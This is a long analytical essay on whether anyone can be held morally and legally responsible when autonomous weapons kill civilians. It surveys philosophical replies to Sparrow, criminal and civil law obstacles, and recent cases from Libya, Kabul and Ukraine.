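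Sparrow can object that the families of the dead want to know who is responsible for the killing, and Himmelreich offers them only someone responsible for a risk. The killer with two captives knew that an innocent person would die, whereas a commander may have had good reason to think that the chance of an atrocity was one in ten thousand. It is reasonable to make her explain why she took that risk, but much less reasonable to convict her of murdering prisoners.

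Himmelreich concedes much of this. By responsibility he means that the commander must explain herself and perhaps apologize. He compares her to the head of a mountain rescue team who sends rangers on a risky mission in which a climber and a ranger die. The head must answer for the decision but is to blame only if it was negligent or reckless. Himmelreich also leaves open how unlikely an outcome can be and still form part of the risk a commander took. He has shown that there is someone to question after every launch, but Sparrow requires someone who can be punished, which is why he rejects the machine as a culprit.

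Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, bases responsibility on the choice to activate the machine. He imagines an automated car factory that runs only after a person presses a button. When a part is missing, the robots redesign the car to do without it, although nobody told them to. Calderonio argues that the robots did not decide anything, because they were still carrying out the process that a person had started.

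He uses this against Sparrow's comparison with parents. Children eventually act without their parents, but he says an AI system always needs someone to start it. The commander could have left the weapon switched off, and she could foresee that it might make errors. He claims only to narrow the gap.

Investigators can trace the press of a button to a person, but this shows only who started the process, not how much of what followed she deserves blame for. A general also sets his soldiers in motion, and we do not conclude that he alone decides anything. Calderonio also describes Sparrow's case as one in which the weapon kills "the wrong person", an error that a commander can expect from time to time. But in Sparrow's own example, the weapon bombs the prisoners deliberately.

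### Sharing the blame along the chain of command

In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* (2013), Marcus Schulzke argues that Sparrow is wrong to look for one culprit. The military hierarchy already divides responsibility among people at different levels and limits what each subordinate may do. Schulzke argues that if armed forces use autonomous weapons within this hierarchy, the weapons' creators share responsibility for what the weapons do with civilian and military superiors.

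Schieman cites a crime by American soldiers near Mahmudiyah, Iraq, in support of a similar view. Private Steven Green slipped away from his checkpoint with three men from his platoon. The group raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl, Abeer Qassim Hamzah al-Janabi, and Green killed her parents and six-year-old sister. The Army had enlisted him under a waiver despite his criminal record. Before the murders, he told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill. During a screening by the unit's combat stress team, he mentioned four times that he wanted to kill Iraqis.

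The failures of Green's superiors do not excuse him, but Schieman argues that the superiors share the blame because they had overwhelming evidence that he could not be trusted with a weapon. A commander who sends out a machine despite similar evidence about it is at fault for the same reason.

Simpson and Müller reach a similar conclusion about child soldiers. They accept that sometimes nobody is fully responsible for a killing by a child, such as when the parents could not have foreseen it. But they see no such gap with the Lord's Resistance Army, which abducted children in Uganda and neighbouring countries and made them fight. Its leader, Joseph Kony, is responsible for the killings, as are his lieutenants who were old enough to know better. Anyone who gives a dangerous tool, such as a rifle or a car, to someone unfit to use it is negligent.

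One of Sparrow's two answers is that the superiors' blame does not replace the killer's. Green was guilty of murder even though his officers were guilty of keeping him in the field. If a machine had done the killing, the officers would still bear their share of the blame, but nobody would bear Green's. Schieman does not think any blame would be missing, since he assigns all of it to people.

The other answer seems stronger. Kony and Green's officers are to blame because they armed people who were plainly unfit to fight. But an army is not negligent if it deploys a weapon that it has tested for years and found to spare civilians more reliably than soldiers do. If that weapon then commits an atrocity that none of the tests gave reason to expect, the comparison with Kony no longer helps us assign blame. It therefore becomes harder to find anyone who was negligent in using a weapon as the weapon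 improves.

### Accepting blame in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept nearly all of Sparrow's argument. They agree that someone must be responsible, that programmers are not, that blaming a machine without feelings is pointless, and that assigning the blame to an officer afterwards is unfair. But they think blaming an officer is fair if she accepted responsibility beforehand. They propose that a president or general sign a "blank check" as a condition of holding the office, taking responsibility for whatever the robots do.

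Champagne and Tonkens compare a leader who agrees to take the blame for robots' crimes to a ship's captain, who accepts blame for what her officers do even when nobody can trace it to anything she did. The captain gets authority and prestige in exchange. A leader who will be punished for the robots' crimes also has good reason to test them carefully or not deploy them. Champagne and Tonkens do not endorse using the robots, and they conclude that nobody should use them if nobody is willing to accept the blame.

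Champagne and Tonkens's proposal would give a court someone to punish, but agreeing to be punished does not make a person guilty. A mother who offers to go to prison for her son's crime does not become the criminal. Sparrow could say that the general who signs has taken on a duty to answer for the atrocity and accept punishment, but that the atrocity still has no culprit. Champagne and Tonkens accept that their proposal keeps one feature of scapegoating, blaming a person who may not have caused the harm, but they argue that the general's informed consent makes this fair.

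Consent also has to be voluntary. The operator who types his name into Arkin's responsibility advisor is less free to refuse than a president, because refusing may end his career. Champagne and Tonkens say that if someone is forced to sign, the responsibility passes to whoever forced them.

### Deaths that are nobody's fault

Simpson and Müller also reject the first premise, at least as a demand for blame. They start with the example of a bridge, which engineers must build to a required standard and inspectors must check, and whose weight limit drivers must respect. If it collapses because a builder put too much sand in the concrete, he is to blame. But if it collapses in a flood of a kind that comes once in 300 years, people may die without anyone having done wrong, because the money needed to make it strong enough might have saved more lives elsewhere.

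They call the required degree of reliability a "tolerance level". A drug can meet such a standard and still harm some patients, in which case the company may owe compensation without deserving blame. For weapons, public authorities would set the standard, engineers would build to it, and commanders would use the weapon only in the conditions it was designed for. Anyone who failed in one of these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone did their part and the weapon still attacked, say, one civilian for every 100 combatants, nobody would be to blame. This assumes that the weapon passes their test of putting civilians at less risk than soldiers would.

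Sparrow can agree about the bridge, since he accepts that there are blameless accidents. But the machine in his example, unlike the flood, picks out people who have surrendered and kills them, which is hard to regard as a tolerable failure. Simpson and Müller's own distinction partly supports him, because they apply the tolerance level to machines whose ends people have set. Their reply also leaves someone to question, because the families can ask a public authority that accepts one dead civilian per 100 combatants to explain its decision.

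The table sets out how far each reply gets with the three kinds of weapon.

| Reply | Profile weapon | Trained weapon | Sparrow's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robillard: the machine does not decide | Works, because people wrote the profile | Works in part; people set the task, but nobody wrote the pattern that caused the error | Fails if a machine can be like a child |
| Himmelreich and Calderonio: the commander controls the risk | Works, because she knows what kind of object it attacks | Works if tests have shown how often it fails | Finds who took the risk, but not who chose to kill prisoners |
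| Schulzke and Schieman: superiors and makers share the blame | Works | Works if they ignored warnings or neglected tests | Leaves out the killer's own share |
| Champagne and Tonkens: a leader accepts blame beforehand | Seldom needed | Useful when nobody could have foreseen the failure | Gives a court someone to punish, who may be innocent |
| Simpson and Müller: some deaths are nobody's fault | Works if authorities have set a defensible standard | Works if the error rate holds in new places | Does not fit a deliberate massacre |

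Sparrow's argument is therefore weakest when applied to the weapons armed forces have now. But for trained weapons, most of the replies to it depend on whether someone measured the failures, passed on the warnings and kept the weapon out of places where nobody had tested it. If an army doesn't do this work, it is to blame for that omission.

### Why the disagreement continues

Oimann sorts the debate by three questions: whether responsibility gaps exist, whether they are a new moral problem, and whether anyone can close them. She thinks much of the disagreement over the first question arises because people are arguing about different things. Some writers deny that there is a gap, on the grounds that engineers and companies have duties when they develop a weapon. Sparrow's claim is about who can be blamed afterwards for how armed forces used the weapon, and a manufacturer's failure to meet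 a safety duty does not settle that.

Writers also disagree about what the weapon resembles. Some compare it to a missile and see its actions as delayed human decisions, so they find no gap in responsibility. Others compare it to a soldier, a subordinate with some discretion, and tend to find a gap. Oimann thinks the weapons are more than tools but not moral agents.

She cites Patrick Taylor Smith among those who think the problem is old. He argues that human soldiers also do things their commanders neither ordered nor foresaw. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) makes the related argument that long-range artillery and strategic bombing had already distanced those who use force from its consequences, and that AI speeds up this trend without changing the underlying moral structure.

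Research by Merel Ekelhof, which Oimann describes, supports the idea that an individual soldier's part in the decision to attack was already small before autonomous weapons. Ekelhof studied how an F-16 pilot attacks a military base with satellite-guided bombs. Other staff plan the mission and approve the target before take-off. The pilot flies to the area, enters the coordinates and presses a switch at a time the computer suggests. But the people who approved the target knew which base they were attacking, while someone who launches an autonomous weapon knows only what kind of target it will look for.

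Oimann finds none of the proposed solutions fully satisfactory. Examining the software may reveal which component caused a death but not who deserves blame. Compensation schemes settle who pays but do not satisfy the wish to see a guilty person punished. John Danaher, a legal scholar, calls the result a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but no one deserves it. Blaming the commander because of her rank may be unfair if she could not have known what the weapon would do.

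### Four gaps instead of one

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue that the term "responsibility gap" covers four different problems. The lieutenant's strike on the family's truck can illustrate all four.

A culpability gap exists when harm occurs and nobody deserves blame for it. If the lieutenant had no reports of refugees and the engineers had tested the profile properly, there may be nobody to punish. Sparrow and most of his critics argue about this kind of gap.

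A gap in moral accountability exists when people can no longer explain their own actions to others. The lieutenant can tell the family's relatives why she launched the munition, but if it was a trained weapon, she might be unable to say why it attacked that truck and not the next one.

Public accountability concerns officials and citizens. A defence ministry may be unable to explain a strike to parliament because the manufacturer keeps the software secret or no one in the ministry understands it. Voters then cannot judge what the army does on their behalf.

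The remaining gap is in active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm. Engineers may not think of the laws of war as their concern, and officers may assume that the engineers have dealt with them. Both groups may lack the knowledge, power or motivation to fulfil that duty.

Seen this way, several replies to Sparrow solve a different problem from the one he raised. Himmelreich's commander must explain why she took a risk, which helps with moral accountability. A president who has agreed beforehand to take responsibility for whatever the weapon does gives the public someone to question. Simpson and Müller's standards assign duties to regulators and engineers in advance, and so address active responsibility. The culpability gap is the hardest to close, because no arrangement can make an innocent person guilty.

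It may also be the least harmful of the four. If everyone did what they should have, it is correct that nobody is blamed. The other gaps can let avoidable deaths continue, because nobody learns why the last one happened or thinks it is their job to prevent the next. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose addressing all four gaps together through meaningful human control, in a broad sense that includes the design of institutions.

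### Whom people actually blame

For *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), Markus Kneer and Markus Christen presented members of the public in the United States, Japan and Germany with a case based on Sparrow's example and examined how far they held the humans and the machine morally responsible. Many participants were willing to hold the machine responsible and partly excused the humans who worked with it. Participants were generally strongly inclined to want someone punished, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody deserves punishment.

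Other psychological research that Oimann cites suggests that people blame a robot more when it is more autonomous. These findings don't show that a machine can deserve blame, since many people can make the same mistake. The participants were also judging a story, and the relatives of someone killed by a real weapon might judge its commander more harshly.

The finding that people partly excuse the humans matters most in practice. The machine could become Elish's moral crumple zone, absorbing blame that would otherwise fall on humans, including the operator. If a government said its weapon made its own decisions, the public might more readily forgive the officers who used it. *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies* (2013) argues that the people involved negotiate who counts as responsible for a robot's behaviour. If so, armed forces and manufacturers have an interest in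 how autonomous the public believes a weapon to be.

### Does the motive matter?

Suppose two colonels, Ames and Brandt, use the same type of autonomous weapon on similar roads, at the same risk to civilians, and each weapon kills a family. Ames chose the weapon to protect civilians. She had read test results in which it hit fewer of them than her own infantry did on this kind of ground. She limited the attack to one hour and a short stretch of road, and sent a second drone to film the results.

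Brandt chose a weapon that sent back no pictures, although he could have used a remotely operated drone that would have done the job equally well. He decided against the drone because its video would have shown his staff who was on the road, and he would then have had to call off some of the attacks or explain why he had not.

On Himmelreich's definition, the colonels had the same control, since each decided whether to impose the same risk. But blame also depends on what a person knew or ought to have known, and here they differ. Brandt did not know about the family because he had arranged not to know. Himmelreich mentions theories that trace responsibility to a "benighting" act, an earlier choice that caused the person's ignorance. Like the driver who knew he had epilepsy, Brandt has to answer for that earlier choice.

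The comparison is less clear if the video would have shown only an ordinary truck, because then the family would have died even if Brandt had wanted to know. Philosophers who think we blame people for the attitudes their actions express would still judge him more harshly than Ames, because he was willing to kill civilians as long as he did not have to see them. Those who care only about the risk he imposed would treat the two alike.

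Good intentions alone do not clear Ames either. If she had wanted to spare civilians but never read the tests, she would have been careless with the lives she meant to protect. Her motive gave her a particular reason to check whether the weapon was safer.

Investigators can rarely prove a motive, but they can establish what each colonel did to learn about the weapon's effects. They can find out whether the colonel asked for the test results, why the staff rejected the weapon with a camera, and whether anyone checked what the first strike had hit before launching another.

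## 2012 onwards: who can be tried and who pays

The philosophers' worry about blame soon became a legal argument. Human Rights Watch (2012) called on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons, partly because the obstacles to holding anyone accountable would weaken the law's power to deter crimes. *Mind the Gap* (2015), a joint report by Human Rights Watch and a law clinic at Harvard, examines each obstacle and concludes that commanders, operators, programmers and manufacturers would probably all escape liability, except in rare cases, such as when a commander deliberately uses the weapon to kill civilians.

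The report calls for individuals to be tried because punishment may deter future offenders and acknowledges that the victims were wronged. The Geneva Conventions also oblige states to prosecute the gravest breaches. Prosecutors have to find a person to charge because they cannot prosecute the machine. International courts try only human beings, and a war crime requires a guilty state of mind as well as a harmful act.

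Suppose a captain's troops have come under mortar fire from farmland. She launches an autonomous aircraft and confines it to ten square kilometres for one hour. Its software was trained on thousands of pictures to recognise mortar crews, and her army's lawyers approved the weapon two years ago. At dusk the aircraft detects seven farm workers carrying irrigation pipes, classifies them as a mortar crew and kills them all.

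### The captain who launched it

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague works under the Rome Statute, a 1998 treaty. Article 30 of the statute requires both intent and knowledge, unless the statute provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence, such as a death, if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". On these facts, the captain is not guilty of the most obvious charge, the war crime of intentionally directing an attack against civilians, because she meant to hit a mortar crew and did not know that the farm workers were there.

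Now suppose she had read that the software sometimes confuses pipes with mortar tubes, and launched anyway. Knowingly taking an unjustified risk is recklessness. Continental European law has a similar concept, dolus eventualis, which covers someone who foresees a possible harm and accepts it. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), Article 30 excludes both, and the ICC confirmed this in its case against Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader. Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, agrees that Article 30 excludes recklessness but reports that lawyers still disagree about dolus eventualis.

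An older treaty, Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, is stricter. It requires states to prosecute people who "wilfully" attack civilians and kill or seriously injure them. Lawyers usually take "wilfully" to include recklessness.

| The captain's state of mind | Rome Statute | Additional Protocol I, on the usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| She meant to kill civilians | Guilty | Guilty |
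| She was virtually certain that civilians would die in an attack on them | Guilty | Guilty |
| She saw a serious risk of hitting civilians and took it | Probably not guilty | Guilty |
| She missed a risk that a careful officer would have seen | Not guilty | Not guilty |

The captain who had read about the pipes could therefore be a war criminal under one treaty and innocent under the other.

Extending the ICC's rule to recklessness would help less than the table suggests. Marta Bo favours such an extension in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021; "mens rea" is the legal term for a guilty state of mind). The extended rule would cover a person who knowingly accepts that an attack aided by artificial intelligence may kill civilians. But she argues that most people who work with such systems would not meet even this lower standard, because the machine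 changes what they perceive. Someone who trusts the software too much does not see the risk and so cannot knowingly accept it, which means automation bias could work as a defence.

The captain might also be at fault for failing to stop the aircraft. Suppose it sends her a picture ten seconds before firing and she does not look. Humanitarian law requires her to verify targets and call off an unlawful attack, but Bo points out that neither Additional Protocol I nor the Rome Statute makes a breach of those precautions a crime in itself. Prosecutors would have to argue that she committed the attack by doing nothing. Most national legal systems accept such arguments when a person had a duty to act, and Additional Protocol I requires states to punish serious breaches that result from a failure to act. The Rome Statute has no such general rule, and its drafters deleted one. The captain must also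 have been able to act, which is doubtful if she had half a second.

The weapon's most likely offence, an indiscriminate attack, also has no clear place in the list of war crimes. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military target, or if it strikes soldiers and civilians without distinction. Neither treaty defines a separate war crime that covers all such attacks. Judges have sometimes treated them as attacks on civilians, as the Yugoslavia tribunal did when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a general who besieged Sarajevo. But it is hard to infer that an attacker aimed at civilians from her failure to take enough care to avoid them.

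Besides war crimes, military courts can try soldiers for negligent homicide or dereliction of duty, neither of which requires an intent to kill. After an American pilot bombed Canadian troops in Afghanistan in 2002 and killed four, the US Air Force found him guilty of dereliction, reprimanded him and docked his pay. Human Rights Watch's conclusion is therefore too broad if it means that no one could be punished at all. But an army has to be willing to bring these charges against its own members, and the captain would have to have been careless.

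### The colonel above her

Command responsibility makes a superior liable for crimes by subordinates. Prosecutors must prove that the superior had effective control over the subordinate, knew or had reason to know of the crime, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish it (Spadaro 2023, *A Weapon is No Subordinate*). Under the Rome Statute, a military commander meets the knowledge requirement if they "should have known" of the crime. Because this standard is lower than intent, some lawyers hope the doctrine could fill the gap.

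Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias propose treating the weapon itself as the subordinate, because a commander can withdraw it, replace it or limit where and when it operates, much as she can with a soldier. Spadaro replies that commanders make the same decisions about every weapon, including rifles, which nobody considers subordinates. The ICC's signs of effective control include the power to promote and discipline people. A commander cannot promote or discipline a weapon, or hand it over to a prosecutor.

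The subordinate must also have committed a crime. The aircraft killed civilians, but it committed no crime because it had no state of mind. Buchan and Tsagourias answer that the harmful act should be enough, since a superior can be responsible even when a soldier has a personal excuse, such as insanity. Spadaro objects that such excuses are exceptions, whereas no machine can ever form a criminal intent. Her objection seems right under current law. If the captain keeps sending out an aircraft that she knows attacks farm workers, it makes more sense to judge her for that decision than for failing to discipline the aircraft.

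The colonel does have a subordinate, the captain. If she used the aircraft to murder villagers and he knew but did nothing, he could be guilty. But if she made an honest mistake, she committed no crime that he could be responsible for.

Human Rights Watch asks what would put a commander on notice of future crimes, and whether one mistaken attack would count as notice only for that aircraft or for every aircraft with the same software. The second answer is more sensible, since those aircraft would probably all misidentify the same pipes. Even then, he would know only that another mistake was possible.

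A mistake can become almost certain over a whole campaign. Suppose that each launch independently has a 2 per cent chance of killing civilians by mistake. A general who orders 200 launches then faces a chance of 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98 per cent, that at least one will do so. He can be nearly sure of this beforehand, although no captain can be sure about her own launch. But Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, points out that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. Similarly, the law does not make a general a criminal merely because he orders 200 air strikes by human pilots knowing that some pilot will probably make a mistake.

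### The company that built it

A war crime has to be connected with an armed conflict. The engineers did their work long before the deaths, perhaps before the war began, and may not have known which army would use the software or where. An engineer who deliberately trained the aircraft to attack civilians could still be guilty, but one who only failed to collect pictures of farm workers had no such purpose.

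Even if intent were not a problem, prosecutors would have to connect the engineer's work to the deaths. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, on autonomous weapon systems (AWS), Bo (2025) expects courts to ask what the developer could have foreseen. A court may be unable to answer that question if nobody can explain why the software classified these people as a mortar crew.

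The families could sue the company for money instead. Human Rights Watch concentrates on the United States because American courts are unusually favourable to people who sue and many manufacturers are there. Contractors have two protections in those courts. The first applies if the government approved precise specifications, the company followed them, and the company did not hide from the government any danger that only the company knew about. The second covers claims arising from combat.

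If the company told the army about the pipes and the army accepted the risk, the first protection applies. If the company hid the problem, it loses that protection but may still have the second. American courts have used the combat exception to reject claims against manufacturers over the Iran Air shootdown and a missile that hit friendly forces near the Kuwaiti-Saudi border.

Even if the contractor had no immunity, the families would have to show that the aircraft was defective. A car's brakes should never fail, so a court can infer a defect from the failure alone. But civilian deaths do not prove that a weapon malfunctioned, because humanitarian law permits some attacks that kill civilians. The families could argue instead that a safer design was possible, but they would need expensive experts to examine software that the government might keep secret. Human Rights Watch found in 2015 that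 American courts did not seem to apply the rules on manufacturing faults to software. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive expressly treats software as a product, but it does not remove an American contractor's immunity.

### The state

The state's responsibility is simpler to establish. Under Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. The captain is a member and the aircraft is her weapon, so a court would not have to settle whether the machine decided anything. Human Rights Watch accepts that one could assign responsibility to the state "relatively easily". Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, shifts attention from individuals to the state.

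The families would not need to prove which officer was at fault. The state could be liable if its testers never tested how the aircraft responded to farm workers, its lawyers did not ask about them and the colonel did not pass on a warning, even if none of these people committed a crime.

But the state owes reparation only if someone broke a rule. If the captain and everyone before her took all feasible precautions, an honest mistake may not break any rule. The state would then still answer for the captain's conduct, but it would owe the families nothing.

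Even when a state has broken the law, victims seldom receive compensation. In international law the claimant is usually another state, which must be willing to bring the case and find a court with jurisdiction. If victims' families sue a foreign army in their own country, the foreign state can generally claim immunity. In 2012 the International Court of Justice upheld Germany's immunity in Italian courts even for war crimes committed in the Second World War.

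The farm workers' families could also sue in the courts of the country that launched the attack. The US government has given up some of its immunity from lawsuits, but not for policy choices, combat or claims that arise abroad, and any of these exceptions could defeat the families' case. Britain's Supreme Court has let relatives of soldiers killed in Iraq sue the government, while preserving protection for high-level policy and decisions made in the midst of fighting. Pressure from another government sometimes works better. The families of the passengers killed by the Vincennes lost in American courts, but received money under a settlement in 1996, after Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice.

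### The review before use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of every new weapon in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask, for example, whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a specific military target. The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

A review covers the weapon's expected use, and the reviewers cannot examine every future attack. The farm workers' case depends on what the reviewers expected. If they had tested the aircraft only in deserts by day, their approval is little evidence of how it would perform over farmland at dusk. They would also need to decide how many errors are too many, and Bo (2025) reports that states have no agreed limit. If engineers later retrain the software, the approved weapon may behave differently even though the aircraft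 looks the same.

Approval can make it harder to blame the captain, because she had reason to trust a weapon that experts had examined. Bo cites the lawyer Paola Gaeta, who suggests that the reviewers might be criminally responsible for a serious failure to carry out the review if Article 36 imposes duties on individuals as well as states, which is uncertain. The treaty does not oblige states to publish their reviews, so the families may never learn what the experts tested.

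### Human-operated strikes also go unpunished

Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor who defends autonomous weapons, objects that this comparison holds machines to a higher standard than soldiers. A soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for an enemy tank is not a war criminal either. In his view, an accountability gap counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the gap that already exists with human soldiers.

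The last American drone strike of the war in Afghanistan supports him. On 29 August 2021, three days after a bomber had killed 13 US service members and many Afghans at Kabul airport, American personnel followed a white Toyota through Kabul for about eight hours. They believed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was preparing another bombing. He worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers he had loaded held water. The strike killed him and nine members of his family, including seven children.

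People chose this target and released the missile. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law. He attributed the error to confirmation bias and poor communication, and disclosed that video had shown a child at the scene two minutes before the launch. In December 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' recommendation to punish no one. The Pentagon offered the family condolence payments.

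A prosecutor would have faced the same obstacle as in the captain's case, because the attackers believed their target was an enemy. Keeping a person in control does not remove this obstacle. Bo (2025) accepts that there is already a gap but denies that it is inevitable. She cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how an analyst can blame the commander's demands, the commander can blame the intelligence, and each can feel innocent. Software gives everyone one more thing to blame. She also doubts that anyone can measure whether the gap would grow, since armies publish too little about human errors.

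Heller is right about honest mistakes, but his argument is weaker for deliberate crimes like the one Sparrow imagined. It also leaves out how much investigators can learn. Said could examine hours of video and question the people who had watched it. An autonomous weapon that sends nothing back may leave no comparable evidence, although one that stored its pictures and classifications might leave a better record than human memory.

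### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

Bo wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, writing in November 2026, cites no prosecution or compensation claim of this kind. His main example is a Russian drone that killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026.

According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, which draws on a New York Times investigation, the operators sent the drone towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. Its software most likely picked out propane tanks, which it had learned to recognise. The drone missed, hit an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. Investigators found no antenna for contact with an operator. Its computer was unencrypted, so they could read the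 code that specified what to attack.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the deaths, since the operators had chosen a category of target and not a victim. But their choice of category may matter more than he suggests. A petrol station is normally a civilian object. It becomes a lawful target only if it contributes to military action, for example by supplying military vehicles, and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. If the operators knew that it was purely civilian, they intended to attack a civilian object, which is a war crime even if they did not intend to kill anyone. If they had good reason to think it supplied the army, prosecutors would have to prove that the operators knew the expected civilian harm would be clearly excessive.

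The ICC has jurisdiction over war crimes in Ukraine even when the suspects are Russian, though it would have to identify and arrest them before it could try them. The drone's code can help establish what it was programmed to search for, but not who ordered the launch. The families can submit claims to the Register of Damage for Ukraine, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023, but the register only records losses and does not pay for them.

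### Three repairs

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, wants states to pay for what she calls "war torts". A tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim money without a criminal conviction. In 2016 she proposed making states liable for serious violations of humanitarian law by autonomous weapons, even when no individual is guilty. In 2022 she extended the idea to any weapon and to civilian harm from lawful attacks. The farm workers' families could then receive compensation even if everyone had taken proper care.

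Human Rights Watch considered a similar scheme, modelled on funds for people injured by vaccines, but doubted that many governments would agree to it. Like Oimann, it objected that compensation punishes no one. Families who need money may still prefer a payment to a trial that never takes place. Whether paying would make armies more careful depends on the amount. At $5,000 a death, the army would pay $35,000 for the deaths of the seven farm workers, less than many guided missiles cost.

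Another option is to make recklessness enough for a conviction. Seven-eighths of the ICC's member states would have to ratify an amendment to Article 30. They could instead amend the definition of a particular war crime, but the change would bind only the states that accepted it. Either way, the new rule should also apply to human-operated strikes, because the crew that ignores a warning about a car is no better than the captain who ignores one about pipes. Bo (2025) warns that courts might turn operators into what Elish calls moral crumple zones. A captain who never received the test results should not go to prison in place of the people who withheld them.

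This problem is easier to prevent if armies assign duties in advance and keep records. The company would have to report every known confusion between pipes and mortars, and the reviewers would have to state the conditions in which they had tested the aircraft. The colonel would have to pass this information on, and the captain would have to record why she thought the area and hour were safe. Anyone who neglected these duties could face discipline, even without proof that they intended to kill. Spadaro thinks command responsibility remains useful for defining what superiors must do to prevent crimes, even though the machine is not their subordinate. Castellanos-Jankiewicz would go further and impose enforceable duties on states and liability on the companies.

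Records help little if only the attacking army can read them, so an outside investigator would need a right to see them. The aircraft would also have to save the picture that led it to fire. If it destroys itself on impact, it must transmit that picture first, which it cannot do when jamming has cut its radio link.

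## 2020 to 2026: too few soldiers, jammed radios and robots in large numbers

In March 2021 a panel monitoring the UN arms embargo on Libya described what may have been an autonomous attack on retreating soldiers. A year earlier, Turkish-backed forces loyal to the government in Tripoli had gone on the offensive against Khalifa Haftar's army. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge, had hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers. It added that these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator.

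The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or that one had chosen its own target in a particular strike. A weapon that can attack without a link may still have been using one. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021) reported a denial by the manufacturer, STM. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, İsmail Demir, who ran Turkey's defence procurement agency, insists that Turkish forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order. The Straits Times' opinion piece *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026) nevertheless cites the panel as finding that a drone attacked without any human decision, which is more than the panel wrote.

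The law professor Hitoshi Nasu thinks the argument over the first death misses the point. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), he argues that a commander can use such a weapon lawfully by confining it to places without civilians, and remains accountable for it. But he writes that sending it after retreating soldiers, knowing that it cannot recognise those who are wounded or trying to surrender, may amount to an order to take no prisoners, which the law forbids.

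The evidence from Ukraine is much fuller. A shortage of soldiers, jammed radio links and the large number of machines gave the armed forces there reasons to hand more of the work to robots.

### Robots on the supply road

In January 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, who was about to become Ukraine's defence minister, told parliament that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and about two million people were wanted for evading the draft. Small attack drones had also made even reaching the front deadly. A Ukrainian soldier quoted in the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* said that in the summer of 2025 Russian forces hit two or three vehicles a day on one highway near Pokrovsk, so troops had to carry supplies on foot.

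Ground robots took over part of this work. The Defence Ministry counted just over 2,900 missions in November 2025 and about 24,500 in the first three months of 2026, according to NDTV's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Carry Out 24,500 Missions This Year* (2026). President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said in April that robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months. By 20 August the year's total had passed 100,000, the ministry said in *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026). Robots completed 31,398 missions in October alone, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026).

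The vast majority of these missions were supply runs. A robot typically carries 200 to 300 kilograms, the ministry says in *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026). If a soldier can carry 25 kilograms of supplies, one robot load replaces eight to twelve trips on foot under fire. The news site Dawat Media 24 reports that some brigades say robots bring up to 70 per cent of their front-line supplies. Robots also evacuate the wounded, lay and clear mines, scout, launch drones and attack.

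Units have a reason to overcount their missions, because they log each successful one in the army's battlefield software and earn points to spend on equipment. The counts cover only successes, so they leave out robots that never arrived. The ministry says each mission "potentially" saves soldiers' lives. The qualification is fair, because commanders may send robots on trips they would never have asked soldiers to make, much as the Air Force did with its drones over Hanoi.

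Figures for Russia's losses are harder to use. In *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, Vivdych (2026) reports that the Ukrainian General Staff's tally since 2022 was only 3,213 on 23 November. The tally for the longer period is smaller, so the two must cover different things, or at least one is wrong.

### How much of this is autonomous

The best-known successes involved armed robots. In January 2026 the Ukrainian company DevDroid released footage of three soldiers approaching a ground robot armed with a machine gun, with their hands up, and crouching on orders from a loudspeaker. The company says that they were Russians and that the robot used artificial intelligence. In April Zelenskyy announced that uncrewed ground systems and drones had taken an enemy position by themselves for the first time in the war. It is not clear how new this was, because the 3rd Assault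 Brigade had already reported taking prisoners with machines alone in July 2025. Capturing a position also does not show that machines can hold it.

Dawat Media 24 reports that human operators had so far remained in control of Ukraine's ground robots, and that rough terrain and electronic interference could still stop the machines. NDTV also describes them as remotely operated. The phrase "using artificial intelligence" may mean only that software helps an operator who still decides whether to fire.

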